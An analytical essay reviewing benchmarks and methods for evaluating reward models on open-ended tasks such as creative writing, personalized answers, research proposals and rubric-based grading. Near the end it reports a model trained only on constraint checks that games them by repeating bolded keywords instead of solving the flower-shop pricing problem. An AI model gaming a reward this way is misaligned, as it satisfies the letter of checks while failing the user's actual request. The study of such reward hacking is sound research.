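Most scalar reward models agree with people about creative writing only slightly more often than chance. Reward models do better at picking the answer that a particular person wanted, usually getting 60 to 75 per cent of pairs right. On research proposals, even language models that can solve advanced physics problems do little better than guessing. None of these tests has an answer key, so a low score may mean that a model judges badly, or only that it disagrees with the few people who supplied the labels.

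### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge writing when neither text contains an obvious error. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, from cover letters and eulogies to poems and fan fiction. One prompt is to write a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each answered every prompt five times.

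An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

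The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7 per cent across the two languages, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9. This table shows all seven reward models and three of the judges:

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
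| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3 (high effort) | LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors, and that judging writing well may require a model to reason in words before it gives a verdict. To support the second conclusion, they compare the scalar models' score of 52.7 per cent with the generative models' 81.8 per cent.

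But 81.8 per cent is one model's score in one language. The three generative models average 64.5 per cent over both languages, which makes the gap about 12 points instead of 29. In English, RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, matches or beats two of the three. All three generative models write out their reasoning, so something else must explain why one did so much better than the other two. Reasoning didn't reliably help the LLM judges either.

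Models also differ in ways the averages don't show. Nineteen times out of 20, a model that guessed would score between 47 and 53 per cent on the English pairs, and between 46 and 54 per cent on the Chinese ones. RM-Mistral-7B scored above both ranges. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored well below the range that guessing would explain, so it must have been responding to something in the texts that the annotators disliked.

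### Which results hold up?

The paper emphasizes how unstable the models are across genres, citing accuracies from 18.2 to 81.8 per cent. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly every score is a multiple of 1/11. That category apparently had only 11 pairs, although the paper gives 20 as the minimum, so the two scores represent 2 and 9 correct answers. Random guessing would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about one time in 15, so chance alone could produce such scores among the 21 models tested.

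Some of the numbers look like mistakes. The English scores of AceMath-7B-RM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B are the same in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, so someone probably copied a row. The other models' scores for English scripts fit a set of 23 pairs, but RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B has 85.9 per cent, which no whole number of correct judgements out of 23 gives. The headline figure also comes from that model, so its results need checking.

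Very few people produced the labels, with only four annotators covering all the English texts. Requiring two out of three annotators to agree is a weak test, because if none of them gives the two responses equal scores, at least two must prefer the same one. LitBench, an earlier benchmark of creative writing, used Reddit upvotes, which come from far more readers. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes also depend on popularity and timing.

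The annotators and the LLM judges also had different instructions. The judges had to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance, while the annotators had detailed standards for each genre, which for scripts included stage directions, sound effects and props. On the English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges agreed with the annotators less than half the time, and three agreed on only 4 of the 23 pairs. The judges seem to have judged scripts by similar standards, which may have been a reasonable reading of their instructions.

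The pairs are also less evenly matched than the paper claims, so they test more than taste. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though a few very long texts account for much of the gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. The rejected Chinese responses have a median score of 1, which the annotators' guide describes as formulaic or flawed and which could even mean that a text was in the wrong language.

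The record of reward models on checkable tasks doesn't fit well with the conclusion that they mainly detect errors. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7 per cent on WritingPreferenceBench with scores of about 95 per cent on RewardBench, but reward models could get some of the higher score by spotting surface differences. On the correctness half of PPE, which has fewer such differences, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 61 per cent and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B 56 per cent, so these models aren't good at detecting errors either. The Llama-based model is about 8 points less accurate on creative writing than on PPE correctness, whereas the comparison with RewardBench gives a gap of about 42 points. A direct test would add errors to the rejected texts in WritingPreferenceBench and measure how much accuracy rose.

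Three of the four scalar reward models could barely predict which text the annotators preferred, even though the annotators usually saw a large difference (average scores of 2.9 and 1.6 in English). Leaving out one of the duplicate rows raises the scalar average only to 53.5 per cent. Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation, because Doubao-1.5-Pro matched 68.7 per cent of the English labels. Training in mathematics did not help AceMath-7B-RM judge poems and speeches, although the larger version, AceMath-72B-RM, had the highest score of the six reward models compared earlier on RewardMATH.

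### What did this particular person want?

Annotators who give a text a single score have to imagine a typical reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular person.

The test uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, an existing dataset. Each question comes from a different user, with a list of about five things that the user wanted the answer to address. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, one that covered the list (the chosen response) and one that deliberately avoided it (the rejected response). Human annotators rated every response out of five. For covering the user's list, the chosen responses averaged more than 4.8 and the rejected ones less than 1.5.

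The reward models saw the question and the responses but nothing about the user. The best scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, picked the intended response in 71 per cent of pairs on average, and Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, did so in 75 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute these scores to the overlap between what one user wants and what nearly everyone wants, such as clear structure and practical advice.

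Other differences between the responses may also help explain the reward models' accuracy. The rejected responses were slightly worse, with ratings 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. They also differed in style, since simple classifiers trained on some of the pairs were 61 to 65 per cent accurate using only the frequency of words like "the" and "of", or features such as sentence length and punctuation. But rewording every response changed the reward models' accuracy by at most about two points, so they probably weren't relying much on phrasing.

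Ma and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Flash the user's list, which is the open-ended equivalent of showing a judge the correct answer. Its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent, so most of its earlier mistakes evidently came from not knowing what the user wanted. The test was easy, though, because Gemini had been given the same list when it wrote both responses.

In practice, a reward model does not get such a list. Adding the user's previous questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. It worked better to train a separate model to predict the list from those questions and give the prediction to the reward model. This often made reward models more accurate than they were with no information about the user.

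To test whether the benchmark predicts the results of steering with a reward model, the researchers steered a very small policy (0.5 billion parameters) with six scalar reward models. An LLM judge scored the policy's responses from 0 to 1 against each user's list. Without a reward model, the policy averaged 0.14.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
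|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and results is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two unrelated rankings of six models would correlate at 0.37 or more about one time in four, though Ma and colleagues describe the relation as strong. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks of personal preference, which were 0.14 at most.

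The correlations depend heavily on one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which has by far the lowest accuracy yet gave the second-best results both times. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. Six models are too few to tell whether its results are a fluke or a sign that the benchmark fails to measure something important. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the policies could over-optimise, and two of the six ended up worse than they began.

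### Who sets the exchange rate?

One person's wishes can also conflict. People want advice that is helpful and cautious, summaries that are short and complete, and feedback that is candid and kind. Past some point, more of one quality means less of the other. A reward model that outputs a single number necessarily weights these qualities against each other, whether or not its developers thought about how it should.

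No checker can say what the rate should be, even when it can measure both qualities. Suppose people ask how much of a painkiller they can take. A direct answer helps 95 out of 100 of them, but the other five have a condition that makes the usual dose harmful. Advice to ask a pharmacist is safe for everyone and gives each person 0.3 of the benefit of a direct answer. If the harm is h times as bad as the benefit is good, then

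value of the direct answer = 0.95 − 0.05h

This is more than 0.3 only if h is below 13. Doctors could establish that five people in 100 have the condition and describe what would happen to them. But they couldn't determine from medical evidence whether that harm is 10 or 20 times as bad as the help is good, and the choice of response depends on this.

The right trade-off between candour and kindness can also differ from person to person. Suppose someone shares a first short story and gets two reviews. The candid one lists the story's main weaknesses and scores 8 out of 10 for candour and 4 for kindness. The gentle one mentions a single weakness, dwells on what works, and scores 5 for candour and 8 for kindness. If candour has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, the candid review scores 4 + 4w overall and the gentle one 8 − 3w. The candid review is better when w is above 4/7, or about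 57 per cent. The right weight might well be above that for a writer about to submit the story to a magazine, and below it for a nervous 12-year-old.

Pairs in which one review is both more candid and kinder can't be used to estimate w, because every weight between 0 and 1 ranks them the same way. Two reward models could both score 100 per cent on such pairs and still rank the two reviews above differently. To find a reward model's w, a researcher would write many versions of a review, vary candour and kindness separately, and look for versions that get equal scores. If the two reviews above tied, the model's w would be 4/7.

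ArmoRM's 42-point drop on RM-Bench gives a rough idea of how much correctness the model would give up for polish. Everyone agrees that correctness should win in that test, so it has a gold label. For candour and kindness, a researcher could measure precisely how much of one a reward model gives up for the other and still not know whether that was the right amount. In the safety part of RewardBench 2, GPT-4o labels responses by written criteria, so whoever wrote the criteria chose how much helpfulness to give up for caution.

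Averaging raters' votes determines how a reward model trades candour against gentleness, and training a policy on that reward can exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer a gentle review to a candid one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gentle review's score will be 0.69 higher. If the starting policy was equally likely to write either review and τ is 0.1, the optimal policy will write the gentle one about 1,000 times as often, so people who prefer candour, as a third of the raters did, will almost never get it.

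### Judging research proposals

Experts also disagree about how to weigh one quality against another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

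At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 per cent of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise this figure. But agreement reached 68 per cent for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, and rose further when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that met both conditions and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77 per cent of the labels.

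The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, which running the experiment could settle. But in 21 per cent, the researchers put different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently, and a more careful reading wouldn't resolve those disagreements.

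The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at its lowest. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The other leading models were statistically no better than chance. They included GPT-5.6-Sol, which had made very few real mistakes in the physicists' audit of physics benchmarks. None of these LLM judges was specially trained for the task, so a reward model trained on such preferences might do better.

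Some of the failures come from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs that compare proposals for different prompts. Its overall accuracy was 60 per cent, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answer the same prompt. Both the researchers and the models saw instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models' explanations relied on the prompt 42 per cent of the time on same-prompt pairs, compared with 5 per cent on the rest. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

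A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web. More time might change both the labels and the models' answers. The 60 per cent figure measures agreement with experts' quick impressions, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

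When researchers can measure the outcome, models look much better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on their choice of experiments for eight AI research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and the score depended on how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It had advantages over a judge in TASTE, because the problem was already chosen and it could use each experiment's results to choose the next.

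Choosing the problem seems to be harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

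## How far can checking be extended into open-ended tasks?

Some parts of a request can be checked even when the whole has no single right answer. Suppose someone wants a letter of at most 120 words to a cousin, Maya, declining the invitation to her wedding on 14 June. The writer is having an operation that week and doesn't want Maya to know. Nobody could write an answer key for the best letter, but any letter that exceeds 120 words, accepts the invitation or mentions the operation is wrong.

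Evaluators make such parts checkable in four main ways. They test constraints with a program, compare a good response with a deliberately flawed one, check a response against a reference answer, or grade it against a list of criteria. All four depend on human judgement, but people do much of the judging when they choose what to check, before they see any response.

### Constraints that a program can test

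IFEval, one of the five benchmarks behind PPE, has 541 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a short program can test, such as "write 450 to 500 words". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) excludes instructions like "write with a funny tone" because it is unclear what would count as following them.

Even simple instructions have borderline cases. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text comparison fails the response because of the asterisks that mark the bold. Zhou and colleagues added a looser test that accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes. Some versions remove the bold marks, for example, or the first line. But removing a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit, so the loose test accepts some responses that it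 shouldn't. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9 per cent of prompts by the strict test and 79.3 per cent by the loose one.

By 2025 many models did well on IFEval, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained them on its 25 types of constraint. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types, and leading models scored below 50 per cent on it. They asked users for constraints they had tried, but kept only those that a Python program could easily test. They acknowledge that this excludes many constraints people really use, and that their own can seem contrived.

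Malik and colleagues took the constraints in RewardBench 2's Precise Instruction Following subset from IFBench. A program can check one of them, "Answer without the letter u", with a single line of code. Yet 14 of the 21 leading models on their 2025 list scored below 50 per cent on the subset, and the best scored 66.3 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

Inability doesn't fully explain these scores. In *Beyond Rubrics*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the right response 45 per cent of the time on 60 of these prompts, and 76 per cent of the time when given a judging guide it had written from the other 100. The guide may have told it to test the constraint first, or how much weight to give the constraint, but the model could evidently do much of the checking already.

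### Flaws planted on purpose

For the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each user's prompt to ask for something slightly different. One user wanted the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three responses labelled worse instead discuss the bombings' influence on post-war relations, their environmental effects, and changes in American public opinion, so each could be a good answer to a different question.

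The labels are fairly reliable because the researchers know what is wrong with these responses without judging their quality. But they checked the method, not every one of the 495 examples, so they could have missed a rewritten prompt close enough to the original that its answer suits both.

Like other planted errors, the flaw may also be easier to spot than those a policy produces on its own. A weak essay on the atomic bomb is more likely to skip an important argument than to answer a different question. But natural flaws are harder to collect. Malik and colleagues mixed inserted errors with natural ones in the Factuality subset because natural errors alone would have left them with fewer prompts.

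Someone also has to decide what counts as a flaw. Almost everyone would agree that answering the wrong question is one. But if an evaluator told a model to make Maya's letter more formal, some cousins would prefer the new version. Planted flaws therefore work best where tastes hardly matter. They also can't be used to score a policy's own responses, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with those.

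### Reference answers

Su and colleagues extended checking to subjects such as medicine, law, economics and psychology by having a language model compare each response with an expert's answer. They took 638,000 multiple-choice questions from college exams and deleted the wrong options, keeping the right one as the reference answer. They also used school mathematics problems whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words and are too long and varied for simple matching rules.

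The grader outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Su and colleagues also tried a softer score based on the grader's confidence. If it outputs 1 with a probability of 0.9, the response gets 0.9, and if it outputs 0 with a probability of 0.7, the response gets 0.3. A half-right answer that the grader confidently rejects still gets close to zero, so the softer score doesn't give partial credit.

A policy with 7 billion parameters trained on these scores outperformed much larger open models on the same kinds of question. However, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked the final test and had also supplied the verdicts used to train the smaller grader. This weakens the evidence, because the policy may partly have learned which answers that model marks as correct.

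The exam questions also had objective answers, so the method covers free-text answers more than open-ended tasks. The grader is given only the last non-blank line of a response. That is reasonable for an exam answer, but in Maya's letter that line would be the signature. A developer could give the grader the whole letter, but two excellent letters might not share a sentence, so someone would have to specify which differences from the reference matter.

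### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, that a person or a language model judges one at a time as met or not met. A well-known example is HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health. Some criteria have negative points, for things a response shouldn't do. Plesner and colleagues give the scoring rule, which in words is

score = (total points of the criteria that the response meets) / (total of all the positive points)

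A rubric for Maya's letter might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says clearly that the writer can't come | 5 |
| Thanks Maya for the invitation | 3 |
| Congratulates the couple | 2 |
| Reveals that the writer is having medical treatment | −6 |

The positive points add up to 10. A letter that declines, thanks and congratulates without mentioning the operation scores 10/10, or 1. If it does all three but mentions the operation, it scores (5 + 3 + 2 − 6)/10, or 0.4.

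Rubrics can cover far more than the other methods because a criterion can be anything someone can put into words. But a judge has to decide whether each criterion is met. This is easy for "thanks Maya", but judging "sounds warm" takes much the same taste as marking the letter without a rubric.

### Five letters to Maya

Suppose a program checks that a letter has at most 120 words and doesn't contain "operation" or "surgery". A grader compares the letter's message with that of a reference letter, which declines without mentioning a medical reason. The third column of results uses the rubric above.

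| Letter | Program | Reference | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, declines, keeps the secret | Pass | Match | 1.0 |
| Reads like a form letter, declines, keeps the secret | Pass | Match | 1.0 |
| Warm, declines, says "I'll be in hospital" | Pass | Depends on the grader | 0.4 |
| Warm, declines, keeps the secret, 150 words | Fail | Match | 1.0 |
| Warm, thanks and congratulates Maya, accepts | Pass | No match | 0.5 |

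Of the three methods, only the program catches the letter that is too long, although the rubric could easily include a word limit. The program misses "I'll be in hospital" because it looks for particular words, whereas a judge using the rubric would recognise the meaning. Planting a flaw doesn't produce a mark for any of these letters, but an evaluator could pair the first letter with the last and check whether a reward model gives the higher score to the one that declines.

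None of the methods distinguishes the first letter from the second, though the difference between them may be the one Maya would notice most. Adding "sounds warm" to the rubric would probably separate them, but the same phrase can sound warm from one cousin and false from another, and a judge who knows neither cousin can only guess how it would sound.

### Choosing the points

The rubric also gives the letter that accepts the invitation a higher score than the one that gives away the secret by mentioning the hospital. Raising the first criterion from 5 points to 7 reverses the order, so that the letter that accepts scores 0.42 and the one that mentions the hospital scores 0.50. Which order is right depends on the person who asked. Someone who reads every letter before posting it might worry little about a wrong reply and a lot about privacy. Whoever sets the points has to decide what that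 person wants, but the rubric was supposed to help answer that question.

Even experts may assign rubric points badly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the points in expert-written rubrics with the views of a panel of five imaginary experts, played by GPT-5.5, on which criteria were essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points, so a response could fail the most essential ones and still get a good mark. This shows that GPT-5.5 and the rubric writers disagreed about importance, but not which of them was right.

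The wording of a criterion can affect scores as much as the number of points assigned to it. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) studied HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some criteria ask for "at least one of the following", so a response that includes one of four listed items gets full points. When the researchers split these criteria into separate items with equal shares of the points, the same responses scored 8 to 16 points lower (out of 100) in the affected conversations. Splitting criteria that ask for "all of the following" raised scores by 19 points.

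The order of the six models Dixit and Hosseini compared didn't change, so bundled criteria may matter little to someone who only wants a ranking. A physician may also have meant "at least one" literally, if any of the four items would be enough for the patient. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that clinicians would have to decide which way of scoring is better.

### What rubrics leave out

Dixit and Hosseini also had five language models look for faults in the physicians' rubrics. By majority vote, the models judged that 89.1 per cent of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the prompt implied, and that 55.9 per cent of the criteria were too rigid or graded the wrong thing. These rates are doubtful because no clinician checked them and the models rarely agreed on where the faults were (kappa between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the type of fault). The same models agreed much better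 on whether a response met a given criterion (kappa between 0.74 and 0.88), which suggests that applying a rubric is considerably easier than judging whether it is a good one.

Physicians' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubric instead. *Beyond Rubrics* criticises one version of this, in which a model writes a new rubric for each prompt before judging the responses. On five subsets of RewardBench 2, the small model Qwen3-8B picked the right response 57.0 per cent of the time without a rubric and 50.6 per cent when it wrote its own first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, did about equally well either way. The criticism doesn't extend to rubrics that people write for benchmarks.

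The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort 200 of Qwen3-8B's mistakes from each subset by cause, using the same catalogue of rubric failures that Aich and colleagues describe. The most common causes were missing criteria (34.2 per cent) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1 per cent). In mathematics and precise instruction following, the rubric often included the right check, but the judge carried it out badly.

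The researchers attribute many of the rubric failures to the model writing the criteria before it sees the responses, when it can't anticipate which difference between them will be decisive. Accuracy fell most on Safety, where Qwen3-8B dropped from 69.6 to 41.1 per cent. In one Safety prompt, the user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labelled better is a refusal. A rubric based on the request alone might require a list of materials and clear steps, and a refusal would fail both criteria.

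They also object that a judge usually applies each criterion separately and unconditionally, which leaves no room for a rule such as "if the request is dangerous, ignore the criteria about detail". They propose a reusable guide for each kind of task, with a procedure as well as principles. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5 per cent. But on pairs of medical responses adapted from HealthBench, similar guides made no significant difference for most judges. General advice may be a poor substitute for criteria that a physician wrote for a particular patient's question.

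### Do enough partial checks add up to intent?

Supporters of checking can argue that the checks don't have to capture everything. Wen and colleagues' simple relation between accuracy and real improvement also applies here if the qualities that the checks miss are normally distributed and independent of those they cover. Checks that cover half the variation in quality between responses would then pick the better of two responses 75 per cent of the time. On this view, evaluators can get as close to intent as they like by adding good criteria.

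The best evidence on how far checking can extend into open-ended tasks comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks and had people write 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Judges got about 58 per cent of the pairs right with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 27 percentage points more with the human rubrics. Some of the human criteria covered requirements that the prompt didn't state, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents, or including rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

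So people can write down much of what a request leaves unstated. But Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of responses that they expected to mislead judges, often because the worse response was longer or better formatted. Explicit criteria should help most with such pairs. Nearly half of the pairs were about code, science or mathematics. A senior reviewer also removed criteria that seemed subjective, so the rubrics barely cover qualities such as the warmth of a letter.

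Critics reply that partial checks measure only what somebody thought to write down. They may be good enough to compare two ordinary responses but still fail in training, when a policy gets no reward for anything else. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this when they trained a Tulu model with constraint checks as its only reward. Its score on IFBench rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2's open-ended requests fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

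One of their prompts shows how this can happen. The model had to work out what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, in an answer with at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. After training, it wrote the keywords in bold over and over, which is an efficient way to meet the constraints but doesn't help find the best price cut.

The 75 per cent figure doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that checked and unchecked qualities are independent. When they compete, as they do in a tiramisu recipe that must not repeat any word, rewarding one reduces the other. More criteria would help with the conflicts that people foresee. Plesner and colleagues found that training on rubrics usually raised a policy's marks on new questions, but those marks also came from rubrics, so they wouldn't reflect a decline in any quality the rubrics left out.

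Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by bringing back a learned reward model. A response that passed a constraint check earned a bonus if the reward model also scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point if it didn't. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, leaving only about a quarter of the original gain. The researchers had to choose the threshold and the size of the bonus, which determine how much constraint-following to give up for better answers.
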